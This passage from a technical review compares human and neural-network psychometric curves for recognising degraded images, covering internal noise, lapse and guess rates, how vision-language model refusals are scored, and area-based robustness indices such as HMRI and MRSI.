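Multiplying the person's total variance by ρ gives 0.64 × 0.0100 = 0.0064, so the person's σᵢ is 0.08. A researcher can compare this with the classifier's σᵢ without adding any noise to the classifier. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* uses the same technique in blocks of 50 trials, the last 25 of which repeat the first 25 in a new order. It reports internal noise as the ratio σₙ/σᵢ, which would be 0.75 here.

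White and Burge found that differences between images accounted for a large share of the variance, and a larger share when the scenes had more uneven depth. These differences affected the three people very similarly. Because the task was judging depth rather than recognising objects, the proportions may not apply to degraded photographs.

Memory is a bigger problem with photographs than with the patches in the depth experiment, which people were unlikely to remember because they were only one degree wide and came from thousands of trials. Someone who has already found the dog in a noisy picture will probably find it more easily the second time, which is a good reason for the 16-category experiments never to repeat a photograph. If people remembered and repeated their first answers, the two passes would agree more often and the estimate of internal noise would be too low. A recognition experiment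 could put several days between the passes.

The double-pass method is at least practical. At 2.2 seconds per trial, running the 1,280 trials of a blur or noise experiment twice would take 94 minutes. Measuring a separate curve for each of 100 images, with 20 repeats at each of eight levels, would take 16,000 trials, or nearly ten hours.

### Ways to make a model's answers vary

Most researchers who want a model to resemble an inconsistent observer add variability to the model or its test images instead. The methods differ in what they vary and what that variation represents.

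| Method | What changes between runs | What the variation represents | What sets its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing from softmax probabilities | The final choice | How evenly the model divides probability among the answers | The scale of the model's scores |
| Dropout at test time | Which internal units are switched off | Uncertainty about what the network has learned | The dropout rate |
| Injected noise | Pixel values or internal responses | Noise in the eye or brain | The experimenter |
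| Repeated sampling from a vision-language model | The generated words | How evenly the model divides probability among possible replies | The sampling temperature |
| New images for each simulated observer | The test images | Differences between images | The image set |

The simplest method is to draw each answer from the softmax probabilities. When the two possible answers are "rabbit" and "duck", let *z* be the log odds of "rabbit", so that its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Drawing an answer with this probability is exactly equivalent to adding a random number from the standard logistic distribution (standard deviation about 1.8) to *z* and answering "rabbit" if the total is positive. The method therefore adds the same amount of internal noise for every image, just before the decision.

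That amount has no particular connection with perception. Halving every log odds leaves the most probable answer to each image unchanged, but at *z* = 2 it lowers the chance of drawing "rabbit" from 88% to 73%. A researcher can get a range of slopes from one classifier by rescaling its scores in this way. Training sets the scale to fit the labels of the training photographs, regardless of how often a person changes their answer.

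Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. If it stays on during testing, the network's answers vary from run to run. A common interpretation is that each run uses one of many networks that the training data could have produced. That is an odd model of a person whose answers vary, since a person's knowledge of dogs doesn't change much between two trials a few seconds apart. Many networks also have dropout only in their last layers, where it cannot imitate noise in the eye.

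A related system called RTNet samples new weights on every pass and adds up evidence until one answer reaches a threshold. Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* that RTNet's response times correlated strongly with people's when classifying digits.

Injected noise comes closest to the psychophysical definition of internal noise. Standard networks tolerate pixel noise poorly, however, so adding it to the pixels will probably raise their thresholds as well as flatten their curves. Adding it to internal responses leaves the image unchanged, but the experimenter still has to choose the layers and the amount. A sensible rule is to increase the noise until the model repeats its answer on a second pass as often as people do, which is 72% of the time in the example. The slope could then be an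 independent test, since it wasn't used to set the noise. The same rule could set a dropout rate or the scale of the softmax scores.

A vision-language model usually generates its answer by random sampling, so repeating a question can produce different replies. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* presented each condition ten times and fitted a Weibull function to the share of "yes" answers. With ten answers, the standard error near 50% is about 16 percentage points. If the reply is a single word and the image stays the same, repeated sampling only estimates the model's probability of "yes", which a researcher with access to the model can often obtain directly. If the model writes out its reasoning first, its answers also vary with the reasoning. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always selects the most probable word, identical inputs should give identical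 answers, and the curve for one image is again a step.

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models multiple-choice questions about images with 19 types of corruption at five severities, and calculated probabilities directly from each model's scores for the options. They found that mild corruption could increase accuracy while making the pattern of probabilities less reliable. They used the probabilities to detect changes within a model, and warned against treating them as calibrated or comparing them across model families.

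Whether a model's answer is its most probable option or a random draw from its probabilities can affect the threshold as well as the slope. Suppose corruption lowers the probability of the right option from 0.9 to 0.4, while each of the three wrong options rises to 0.2. The right option is still the most probable, so a curve based on the most probable answer stays at 100% for this question. A curve based on random draws falls from 90% to 40%, below a 50% threshold. Researchers who compare models with people therefore need to say which kind of answer they used.

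*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, the study of scatter plots, left the model deterministic and varied the images. Each of its 100 simulated participants received 400 new pairs of plots at every starting correlation. This works well for estimating how results vary from one set of plots to another, but it gives the model no internal noise.

The lack of internal noise matters in that study because the task was to choose the larger of two correlations. White and Burge explain that the threshold in this kind of task is proportional to the total spread, so internal noise raises it. If people and a noiseless model have equal thresholds, the images must add more error to the model's judgements than to people's. The model's close match with the human average could therefore mean that people extract the correlation from each plot more precisely, but their internal noise cancels the advantage.

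### Ducks and rabbits

The duck and rabbit study, *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, compares the slopes of people's curves with those of classifiers given artificial variability. Its six generator settings were guidance scales, which control how strongly the image generator follows the text. Twenty people saw each of the 300 images for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". The researchers excluded one person whose responses looked unrealistic.

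For each of eight classifiers, the probabilities of two duck classes and of three rabbit classes were averaged, and the two averages were rescaled to add up to one. One answer per image was then drawn at random from the rescaled averages, and the draws were repeated to simulate 19 observers. The rescaling hides any doubt about whether the picture shows either animal. If a classifier gives the duck classes an average of 0.0003 and the rabbit classes 0.0001, its simulated observers still answer "duck" 75% of the time.

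Seven of the eight classifiers had steeper curves than people at all six guidance scales. Averaged over the scales, the human slope was 6.0, and the slopes of these seven ranged from 6.9 for CORnet-S to 7.8 for ConvNeXt, or 17% to 32% steeper. AlexNet's curve was steeper than the human curve at three scales and shallower at the other three.

A second experiment, with elephants and rabbits and 20 other people, gave a weaker result. Classifiers had steeper slopes than people in 33 of the 48 comparisons, compared with 45 of 48 for ducks and rabbits, and only ConvNeXt's slope was steeper at every guidance scale. At the highest scale, five of the eight classifiers had shallower slopes than people, although the study describes the patterns in the two experiments as similar.

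It is hard to tell which of these differences exceed chance. Most of the published 95% intervals for the duck and rabbit slopes lie entirely below the slopes themselves. For example, the human slope at a guidance scale of 5 is 6.20, but its interval runs from 4.39 to 5.89. The 19 simulated observers for each classifier also saw the same ten images at each mixture, so differences between them reflect only the random draws, not the effect of using different images.

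The researchers suggest internal noise, decision strategies and fatigue as possible reasons for the shallower human curves. By the variance formula, internal noise could explain the whole average gap if people had more of it than the softmax draws gave the classifiers, and if the excess made up about 26% to 42% of people's total variance. Careless errors could also explain some of the gap, because the study reports the slope of the plotted curve, and an error rate of 5% at each end would lower that slope by a tenth. The classifiers' steeper curves are therefore weak evidence that they divide ducks from rabbits more sharply than people do. Those curves would probably have been steeper still if the researchers had used each classifier's most probable answer instead of a random draw.

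The study's finding about the position of the curves is more secure, because internal noise should mostly flatten a curve like this without shifting it. People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" just below the middle of the mixing scale, by between 0.006 and 0.031. The classifiers switched earlier, between 0.036 and 0.138 below the middle. They could also tell the animals apart, since seven of them correctly identified all 120 images made from a pure "duck" or "rabbit" prompt, and AlexNet missed one.

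Moving along the horizontal axis in this experiment replaces evidence for a duck with evidence for a rabbit. The picture is clear at both ends, so the axis does not measure degradation. The slope shows how sharply an observer divides two categories, which need not predict how quickly that observer stops recognizing a dog as noise increases.

### Accuracy against response time

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022) used degraded photographs in *SATBench*, but plotted accuracy against response time. They tested 148 people online with the 16-category task. Some saw noisy images, some saw blurred ones, and the rest saw colour and greyscale photographs. Participants had to answer at a beep, which sounded between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the picture appeared. All the networks could give an answer before they finished processing, and the number of processing steps served as their response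 time.

People's curves were about equally steep at every level of noise and blur. The network MSDNet had steeper curves on average, and their steepness changed a lot between moderate and strong degradation. Another network, SCAN, had much shallower curves than people. Networks of a third design, CNet, had slopes roughly in the human range, but no network's slope stayed as constant across levels as people's did.

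These networks give the same answer to the same image after the same number of steps, so their time curves are also pooled curves. Accuracy rises because some images need more steps than others. A human time curve also includes variation in how quickly the same person processes the same image, so the variance argument applies here too.

"Steepness" in *SATBench* is the average curvature of a fitted Weibull function, so it too differs from slope. Curvature measures how sharply a curve bends, and a straight line has none, however steeply it rises. Curvature also depends on the units of both axes, and milliseconds have no natural conversion to processing steps. *SATBench* matched the five human response times to the networks' five steps. The fitted Weibull function always rises to 100%, but timed human accuracy reached only about 75%, so a low ceiling can also affect the measured steepness.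 SCAN's low steepness partly reflects the small range of accuracies it covered.

Neither *SATBench* nor the duck and rabbit study directly measures how slope changes with degradation. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) comes closer in that it follows a slope across noise levels. That slope steepened gradually for people and more abruptly for standard convolutional networks. But it relates how often observers confuse two categories to the inferred cost of confusing them, so it is not the slope of a psychometric function.

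### Slopes against degradation

A direct comparison needs psychometric functions for people and models on the same scale of degradation. De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, fitted such functions to 14 people and four networks that sorted photographs into animals and vehicles. The researchers degraded the photographs by removing fine detail, removing coarse structure or scrambling the positions of the image's components. People tolerated more of all three kinds of degradation than any of the networks did. The study's tables give the thresholds at 80% correct but not the slopes.

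Its curves also reflect other sources of spread. Each person saw each photograph only once, and the human curve combines answers from all 14 people. If midpoints vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total spread in the earlier example rises from 0.10 to √(0.0100 + 0.0025) = 0.112, which makes the combined curve about a tenth shallower than any one person's. The networks' answers were deterministic because the researchers rounded each output to "animal" or "vehicle", but they averaged the results of ten separately trained copies of each network. Differences between the copies could flatten a network's curve in the same way.

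In *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*, Zhu and Baldwin (2026) had twenty people and a range of convolutional networks identify four letters in noise or with their parts displaced. They fitted a separate curve to each person's responses, with threshold and slope free, the guess rate fixed at 25% and the lapse rate fixed at 1%. The main results concern the thresholds. For instance, people tolerated about half as much noise as the networks, which had been trained on noisy images.

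The human slopes from these fits would be rough estimates in any case. Zhu and Baldwin ran three staircases of at least 30 trials for each eye and condition, and staircases place most trials near the threshold. They tested the networks on 200 images at each of six fixed levels. To compare slopes well, an experiment would need to test people at fixed levels too, and show at least some of the images twice.

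## The ends of the curve: errors on clear images and guesses on unrecognisable ones

The guess rate and the lapse rate set the height of each end of a psychometric function. In *The psychometric function I*, Wichmann and Hill treat both mainly as nuisances to correct for, since they reflect guessing and inattention rather than vision. But a person and a classifier can reach the same height at either end for different reasons.

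### Slips and repeated mistakes

A person who misnames a clear photograph has often slipped, perhaps by blinking or clicking the wrong icon. The slip could have happened on any trial, and the same person would probably get the photograph right a minute later. But a classifier that labels a clear picture of a boat "truck" will make the same error every time it is shown that picture.

A classifier that makes errors on clear images may really confuse boats with trucks, but the test's labels can also be at fault. For example, a photograph labelled "car" might mainly show a bicycle. People who answer "bicycle" are then marked wrong too, whereas a network trained on the same collection may have learned how its images tend to be labelled.

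The mapping from classes to categories is another possible cause. Jang and colleagues used 16 categories, each a single ImageNet class, and took the one with the highest probability as the network's answer. If a network gives most of its probability to "tiger cat", which was not one of the 16, its answer depends on the small probabilities it gives to "tabby cat" and the other 15.

One parameter λ can describe both slips and repeated mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction *q* of the images wrong even when they are clean. In heavy noise it is right about these images with probability γ, as with any others. As the noise clears, its answers to them settle on something wrong, at the same rate *F* at which its other answers become right. The pooled curve is then

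$$\psi = (1-q)\,[\gamma+(1-\gamma)F] + q\,\gamma\,(1-F) = \gamma+(1-\gamma-q)F$$

This is the usual psychometric function with λ = *q*. A λ of 5% gives the same curve whether a person slips at random on some images or a classifier always gets the same 5% wrong.

Showing each clear image twice separates independent slips from repeatable errors. Suppose a person and a classifier each get 50 of 1,000 clear images wrong on each pass. If all the person's errors are independent slips, the person will get only two or three images wrong both times, whereas the classifier will repeat all 50 errors.

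Most people will probably fall somewhere in between, because some photographs are ambiguous. If 20 images are wrong both times, a fraction *q* that the person always gets wrong and a slip rate *s* on the others must satisfy

$$q+(1-q)s = 0.05, \qquad q+(1-q)s^2 = 0.02$$

which gives *q* = 0.019 and *s* = 0.032. About 19 of the 50 errors on each pass are therefore repeated mistakes and 31 are slips. As with the double-pass measurement of internal noise, the passes should be days apart.

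For a classifier, it is more useful to change something that shouldn't matter, such as moving the crop by a few pixels, or to try another rule for combining classes. An error that disappears under another sensible rule probably came from the original rule. To find wrong labels, people have to look at the photographs.

### Lapses as exploration

Some lapses may be exploratory choices rather than accidents. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained 17 rats to judge whether a one-second stream of clicks, flashes or both was faster than 12.5 per second. The rats went right for fast and left for slow, and got water for correct answers. They made errors even at the most extreme rates. Their lapse rates, summed over the two ends of the curve, averaged 21% for clicks, 17% for flashes and 6% for both together.

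To test whether rats just pay more attention when they get clicks and flashes together, the researchers added trials with both in which the flashes always came at 12 per second, too close to the boundary to help. These trials should have attracted as much attention, but the rats lapsed more often on them than when the flashes matched the clicks.

The researchers then made the reward on the right 1.5 times larger, which reduced errors at the fastest rates and left errors at the slowest rates unchanged. Making it 1.5 times smaller increased errors at the fastest rates only. A rat that had missed the stimulus would not know which kind of trial it was on, so a change in its guessing should affect both ends of the curve. Errors from clumsy movements should not depend on the reward. When a light showed where the water was, the rats were right about 99% of the time, whatever the reward.

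Pisupati and colleagues conclude that the rats were exploring, sometimes choosing the action that seemed worse to find out what reward it gave. Each change in reward size involved only three rats, but *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* reports evidence for the same explanation in two monkeys. The monkeys learned more from rewards in the sessions in which they lapsed more, whereas fatigue should have produced the opposite pattern.

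There are rival explanations for apparent lapses. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* argues that earlier trials can cause them by biasing the starting point of a decision. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that mice switch between several states of performance, so their errors may come in clusters rather than at a constant rate.

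People who know what the 16 icons mean have little reason to explore, but they may take less care when nothing depends on the answer. In the theoretical model of *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026), a larger reward for correct answers lowers the lapse rate and steepens the curve, while the threshold stays roughly the same. Part of a person's λ may therefore depend on pay and instructions. A trained classifier with fixed weights doesn't explore or save effort, so neither contributes to its λ. Offering people a bonus for correct answers on clear images would be a cheap way to measure how far their λ falls.

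### How one slip can flatten a curve

Whatever causes the errors on clear images, the fit has to allow for them. Suppose an observer in a 16-way task gets 49 of 50 images right at the clearest level, where the curve under consideration has *F* = 0.9999. With λ fixed at zero, the predicted chance of an error is

$$1-\psi = (1-\gamma)(1-F) = 0.9375 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.000094$$

The 50 answers then contribute 49 ln(0.999906) + ln(0.000094) = −9.28 to the log-likelihood. With λ = 0.02, the chance of an error is 0.0201 and the contribution is −4.90. Allowing for lapses raises the log-likelihood by about 4.4, which makes these answers about 80 times as probable.

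If λ is fixed at zero, the fit can improve only by lowering *F* at the clearest level. A logistic curve with the same midpoint would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to predict 98% correct there. A curve that wide would fit the answers at other levels poorly, so the fitted curve widens by less.

Wichmann and Hill give an example from a two-way task with six levels. After 299 trials, the fitted slope was 1.045. They then supposed the observer blinked on the 300th and last trial, at the highest level, and guessed wrong. The slope dropped to 0.560 when the lapse rate λ was fixed at zero, but was 1.062 when λ was free to vary, with λ estimated at 0.014.

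That example exaggerates the effect because it includes a clear level far from the others, so they also simulated more ordinary arrangements. Fixing λ at zero made slopes up to 30% too shallow and moved thresholds by up to about 8% of the stimulus range. Extra trials narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing the bias, so with 960 trials the 95% interval often missed the true value. Fixing λ at another small value worked only if the true lapse rate was within about one percentage point of it.

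A wrong λ can also produce a false discovery. When Pisupati and colleagues fitted their rats' answers assuming no lapses, the rats seemed to combine clicks and flashes better than is theoretically possible. The same happened when they used one lapse rate for all conditions or kept every lapse rate below 10%. When they fitted a separate, unrestricted lapse rate for each condition, the rats' performance matched the theoretical limit.

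Some comparisons of models still use formulas that restrict the ends of the curve. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* fits a Weibull function that runs from 0 to 1, with neither a lapse rate nor a guess rate. If a model sometimes answers "no" to an obvious pattern, the fit can only account for this by changing the threshold or the slope. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, the duck and rabbit study, includes λ for both people and classifiers but makes it equal at both ends, although in the rats one end moved without the other.

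### Enough clear images to estimate λ

Letting λ vary is not enough to remove bias if the data contain no information about it. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins describes a 2012 attempt to repeat Wichmann and Hill's simulations. Fixing λ at zero again gave biased results. Wichmann and Hill had reported that freeing λ removed the bias, but in the repeated simulations thresholds and slopes were still systematically wrong, especially when an adaptive procedure chose the stimulus levels.

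Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide to a fitting program that Prins helped to write, shows how this happens. It simulates an observer who never lapses, in a two-way task with 600 trials at each of five levels. The observer scores only 85% at the highest level, so the data don't show where the curve levels off. By default, the program estimates a lapse rate of about 10%. Curves with lapse rates of 0%, 7% and 10% look almost the same over the tested levels, although their midpoints and slopes differ. The 3,000 trials barely reduce the uncertainty about the lapse rate.

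The remedy is to include some trials with images so clear that any error is almost certainly a lapse. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes a similar technique, in which a fixed proportion of trials are easy "catch trials" that run alongside an adaptive procedure without affecting it. For a classifier, running all the clean test images is enough. If it gets 40 of 800 wrong, its estimated error rate on images of that kind is 5%, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

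The top of the scale should also be the same for people and networks. Jang and colleagues tested networks up to an SSNR of 1 but people only up to 0.75, because people's accuracy had stopped improving there in a pilot study. If the noise remaining at 0.75 still caused a few human errors, the fit would count them as lapses.

Palamedes Toolbox also suggests estimating one lapse rate from several conditions together, since a lapse should not depend on the stimulus. This gives a steadier estimate, but the same assumption was misleading for the rats, and it is risky for classifiers too. The "no noise" images of Geirhos and colleagues were grey and low in contrast, and a network may misname more of those than of the ordinary photographs at the clear end of another test. It is safer to measure the error rate on clear images separately for each type of degradation, and to share λ only if the results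 agree.

### Clean accuracy lost by training in noise

A network's threshold can improve while its accuracy on clean images falls, as happened in Jang and colleagues' first attempts at noise training, before they mixed clean and noisy images. They trained copies of VGG-19 on the 16 categories, each at a single SSNR of 1.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1, and tested each copy on new photographs across the whole range. Lowering the training SSNR shifted the curve towards low signal, so the network needed less signal to recognise a photograph, but it also reduced accuracy on clean photographs. At an SSNR of 0.1, the task became too hard for the network to learn properly.

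Reporting only thresholds can hide a high error rate on clear images, as two invented networks show. Both have logistic curves with a width of 0.30 in a 16-way task. The first has a midpoint of 0.54 and a lapse rate of 2%. The second has a midpoint of 0.25 but misnames 30% of clean photographs. Their 50% thresholds are 0.54 and 0.29, so the second looks much more robust. But it would be a poor choice for ordinary photographs, and its curve looks nothing like a person's.

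"Lapse" is a poor name for these errors because it suggests inattention. The single-level network made them because it had learned to recognise objects in noise, and a photograph without noise was unfamiliar to it. Such a network could even do best near its training level and get worse as the image became clearer, as happened with the AlexNet that Yoshihara and colleagues trained only on blurred photographs. A psychometric function can't describe that pattern, because it never falls as signal increases. The fitted upper limit would be a compromise, and λ would not be the error rate at any particular level.

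### When a model declines to answer

Vision-language models can also err by refusing to answer or by replying in a form that a scoring program cannot read. These errors act like lapses if they are equally common at every level of degradation, but they change the shape of the curve if they become more common as images get worse.

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small models to name an object inside a red box, with four options. One model, SmolVLM2, was right on 85% of the clean images when it had to pick one of the four. Given a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", it picked that option on 96% of the clean images. When the fifth option was "I don't know", it picked it on 48%. Scoring these replies as errors would give the model an apparent lapse rate of at least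 96% or 48%, depending on the wording, compared with about 15% when it had only four options.

The other four models chose the first wording more often as the fog thickened and their accuracy fell, a pattern that lapses would not produce. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, report the same pattern for pixel noise. They asked models to sort 1,000 photographs into ten categories and let them answer "unknown". The models answered "unknown" more often as the noise increased, and were much more accurate on the images they did classify. Some rejected very noisy images even when not told they could.

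The rule for scoring refusals can determine whether a model falls above or below a 50% threshold. Suppose that at some noise level a model answers 40% of the images in a 16-way task and gets 90% of those right. Its accuracy is 90% if refusals are left out, 36% if they count as errors, and about 40% if each earns the 1/16 credit expected from a blind guess.

Refusals can also create false differences between conditions. *Losing the Plot* (2025), a study of damaged charts, found that some commercial models occasionally mentioned poor image quality, mostly for blurred images and rarely for noisy or partly covered ones. If they also refused mostly on blurred images, their blur curves would look worse than their noise curves for a reason unrelated to recognition. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), naming the corruption in the question lowered GPT-4o's accuracy for 14 of 15 corruptions,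 by 4 to 14 percentage points. The researchers think this happened because the models replied that they could not answer. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, was mostly unaffected.

The simplest solution is to force a choice, as the human experiments do. Fauzan and Surya recorded the option letter most likely to be the model's first word, so every question had a readable answer. SmolVLM2 never stated its confidence in the requested format, so a program that scored its written replies might well have lost data. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) has a good format for studying refusals. It reports the proportions of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each severity, up to a completely black image, and repeats the questions without the option to abstain.

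### Always answering "cat"

At the other end of the curve, an observer sees nothing useful and has to guess. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, people's errors were spread fairly evenly over the 16 categories, although confusions between animals were more common. The standard networks were strongly biased towards a few answers, such as "hare", "cat" and "couch" in pixel noise at an SSNR of 0.5 or below. In cloudy noise at 0.3 or below, their most common answers were "hare", "owl" and "cat".

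Pooled accuracy cannot reveal this. Suppose an observer who sees nothing gives answer *k* with probability *p*ₖ, whatever the picture. Each category makes up 1/16 of the test, so the expected accuracy is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{16} \frac{1}{16}\,p_k = \frac{1}{16}$$

because the probabilities add up to one. An observer who always answers "cat" is right on 100% of the cats and 0% of everything else, and scores 6.25%, the same as one who picks an icon at random.

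The bias is also hidden higher up the curve. Suppose two observers each recognise an image with probability *F*. When they fail to, one always says "cat" and the other guesses evenly among the categories. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| *F* | Biased observer, cats | Biased observer, each other category | Biased observer, pooled | Even guesser, every category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
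| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The pooled curves are identical, but separate curves for each category would show the difference, because the biased observer's curve for cats is flat at 100% and the curves for its other categories start at zero. A researcher who tested only cats would conclude that the observer could recognise them in pure noise.

When Jang and colleagues measured thresholds for individual images, they had to account for biased guesses. At an SSNR of 0, with no photograph present, the standard VGG-19 was strongly biased towards "bison", and the noise-trained version was still biased, but towards "hare". Photographs of those animals could therefore count as recognised when they were invisible. The researchers excluded the affected images, along with those that a network could not reliably classify even without noise. This left 723 of the 800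 images for the standard network and 716 for the noise-trained one.

Chance-level accuracy on yes-or-no questions can hide an even simpler bias, towards one answer. Fauzan and Surya also asked their models whether the object in the box belonged to a named category, and "yes" was correct half the time. In the thickest fog, three of the models got 0% or 1% right when the answer was "yes" and at least 99% when it was "no". Their pooled accuracy was 50%, the same as chance, but they were answering "no" almost every time, with an average probability of at least 92%.

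The guess rate equals one divided by the number of options only if the test is balanced. If 30% of the photographs were cats, always answering "cat" would score 30%. In an early version of Fauzan and Surya's four-way task, models scored only 11% to 16% on blank images, where chance is 25%, because some categories appeared more often as wrong options than as right ones. After the researchers matched these frequencies, the models scored 24% to 30%. When the options change from question to question, it is worth checking γ on blank images before fixing it. In the balanced 16-way task, an observer who favours one answer still scores 6.25% on blank images, but counting how often the observer gives each answer at every level would reveal the bias.

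## Scoring the match between two whole curves

A model's curve and a human curve rarely agree at every level of image degradation, so deciding whether they match requires a rule for weighing the differences. Some rules compare the areas under the curves and others compare fitted parameters, and the same pair can match under one rule but not under another.

### Area under the curve

The area under an accuracy curve, divided by the length of the axis, is the average accuracy over the range tested. RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016), in *PsyPhy*, used it to summarise the performance of five networks, including AlexNet and VGG-16, under blur, occlusion, noise and other changes. For each network and each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they chose the training photograph that the network classified correctly with the highest score, which they call the preferred view. They degraded these 1,000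 photographs in 200 steps, with the mild levels closest together, and recorded how many the network still classified correctly at each step.

Starting from preferred views puts the top of every curve near 100%, so later errors come from the degradation. But this removes the errors on clear images that the lapse rate measures, and it tests each network on its own easiest photographs. The areas therefore overstate how well the networks would do on ordinary photographs, and a difference between two networks may partly come from their being tested on different ones.

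RichardWebster and colleagues smoothed each curve instead of fitting a psychometric function, replacing every score with the average of 15 neighbouring ones. This assumes nothing about the curve's shape, so it can preserve a broad dip that a psychometric function would hide. Smoothing hardly changes the area under each curve, but it turns a sudden collapse into a decline about 15 steps long and gives no threshold or lapse rate to compare.

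RichardWebster and colleagues also ran AlexNet five times with dropout, switching off a random half of the units in two late layers. The runs mostly followed the same course, which they took as a sign of stability. Still, in more than half of the experiments, two runs differed by over ten percentage points at some level, and the largest gap was 16.5 points. An area score averages out such gaps, so it is steady but a poor guide to performance at any single level.

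The human data include only one point on each curve. Twenty-four people each answered five trials at one fixed level of each change, giving about 120 answers per point. That is enough to estimate accuracy at that level to within a few percentage points, but many different curves pass through one point. In the classification task, people also chose among three options while the networks chose among 1,000, so guessing would give people 33% accuracy and the networks 0.1%. RichardWebster and colleagues found rough agreement between people and networks in only two of eleven experiments, which is evidence of differences at the tested levels but does not compare whole curves.

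*Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable* (Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up on face recognition, rescaled the scores so that chance became zero. The usual correction for guessing is (*p* − γ)/(1 − γ), which turns 60% correct with three options into 40%. This correction does not make tasks with different numbers of options equally hard, because ruling out one of three faces helps more than ruling out one of a thousand.

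The same study shows what curves can add to an accuracy score. Two programs, FaceNet and OpenFace, were both presented as implementations of the same Google system. FaceNet had the higher reported accuracy on a standard test (99.2% against 92.9%), but in most of the experiments its accuracy collapsed at milder degradation than OpenFace's.

### Where the experimenter stops

Blur has no natural maximum, so the area under a blur curve depends on the strongest blur tested. Suppose that in a 16-way task, one network is right on 90% of images up to a blur of 8 pixels, another is right on 70% up to 16 pixels, and both are at chance beyond those points. If the test stops at 10 pixels, the first network has the larger area, with an average accuracy of 73% against 70%. If it stops at 20 pixels, the second has the larger area, with 57% against 40%.

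RichardWebster and colleagues warned about this themselves. Nicholson (2020) responded in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* by fitting logistic curves. The study tested models that try to find the same pedestrian across different cameras, and it had no human participants. Nicholson expected accuracy to fall to nearly zero under strong degradation. If it does, adding still stronger levels only extends the flat tail of the curve, which should barely move the fitted midpoint. The tested levels must still include the fall, because otherwise the midpoint is extrapolated.

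Nicholson's threshold is the degradation at which a model keeps half of its own clean accuracy, and this creates another problem. A model that drops from 90% to 45% when 30% of the picture is hidden has a threshold of 0.30. One that drops from 10% to 5% when 40% is hidden has a threshold of 0.40 and looks more robust, although it is nearly useless throughout. Nicholson saw this happen with a network trained only on ImageNet, and advises reading the threshold together with the clean accuracy. (The thesis states that lower thresholds mean more robustness, but on an axis of increasing degradation it should be higher ones.)

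A scale with fixed ends, such as SSNR or visual change, avoids the stopping problem. On such a scale, if every image is recognised up to its own threshold and never beyond it, the area equals the average threshold. But the area still hides the shape of the curve, as the averages of Systems A and B did in the first section.

### Area relative to people

Shen and colleagues designed two scores that keep track of where each curve is ahead. Let *A*ₕ be the area under the human accuracy curve and *A*ₘ the area under the model's, both plotted against visual change from 0 to 1. Let *L*ₕ be the area between the curves wherever people are ahead, and *L*ₘ the area between them wherever the model is. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) are

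$$\text{HMRI} = 1-\frac{L_h}{A_h}, \qquad \text{MRSI} = \frac{L_m}{A_m}$$

With a human area of 0.80 and a human lead of 0.12, HMRI is 1 − 0.12/0.80 = 0.85, so the model reproduces 85% of human performance. If the same model also leads by 0.03 elsewhere on the axis, its own area is 0.80 − 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.71, and its MRSI is 0.03/0.71 ≈ 0.04. HMRI equals 1 only if the model matches or exceeds human performance at every amount of visual change. In a 16-way task, HMRI stays above zero in practice, because a model that only guesses has an area of 0.0625 and would score about 0.08 here.

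Shen and colleagues based the human curves on about 70,000 answers to degraded images from their 7,718 participants, or roughly 5,000 for each of the 14 corruptions. They compared these curves with those of 21 models. Under Gaussian noise, no model reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy. The three that came closest, including the vision transformer DINOv2, were more accurate than people only when visual change exceeded 0.85. People's lead over the models was largest under blur. The newest of these models date from 2023, so the results do not cover current models.

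An HMRI of 1 is also a stricter standard than it seems, because even a second group of people can fall short of it by chance. Suppose the second group has the same true curve as the first, and chance moves each measured curve by about 2 percentage points at every level. The gap between the curves then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The first group's lead, counted as zero wherever it trails, averages about 0.4 times that, or 1.1 points, so the second group would score 1 − 0.011/0.80 = 0.986. It is therefore better to compare a model's HMRI with the score a new group of people would get than with 1.

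The two indices can also rank models differently. Under uniform noise, the vision transformer DeiT-B had a higher HMRI than its smaller relative, DeiT-S, but a lower MRSI. DeiT-B stayed closer to human performance up to a visual change of 0.8, but its accuracy then dropped far below that of DeiT-S. Which model is more robust depends on how often images degraded beyond that point occur in use.

Shen and colleagues also retrained some networks on images corrupted across their own range of strengths. For ResNet-50 under glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, HMRI rose from 0.57 to 0.77 and MRSI from 0.003 to 0.024. Because the network was retrained on the corruption used in the test, the rise is weak evidence that it handles unfamiliar degradation more like people do.

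### At least as robust as people, or the same as people

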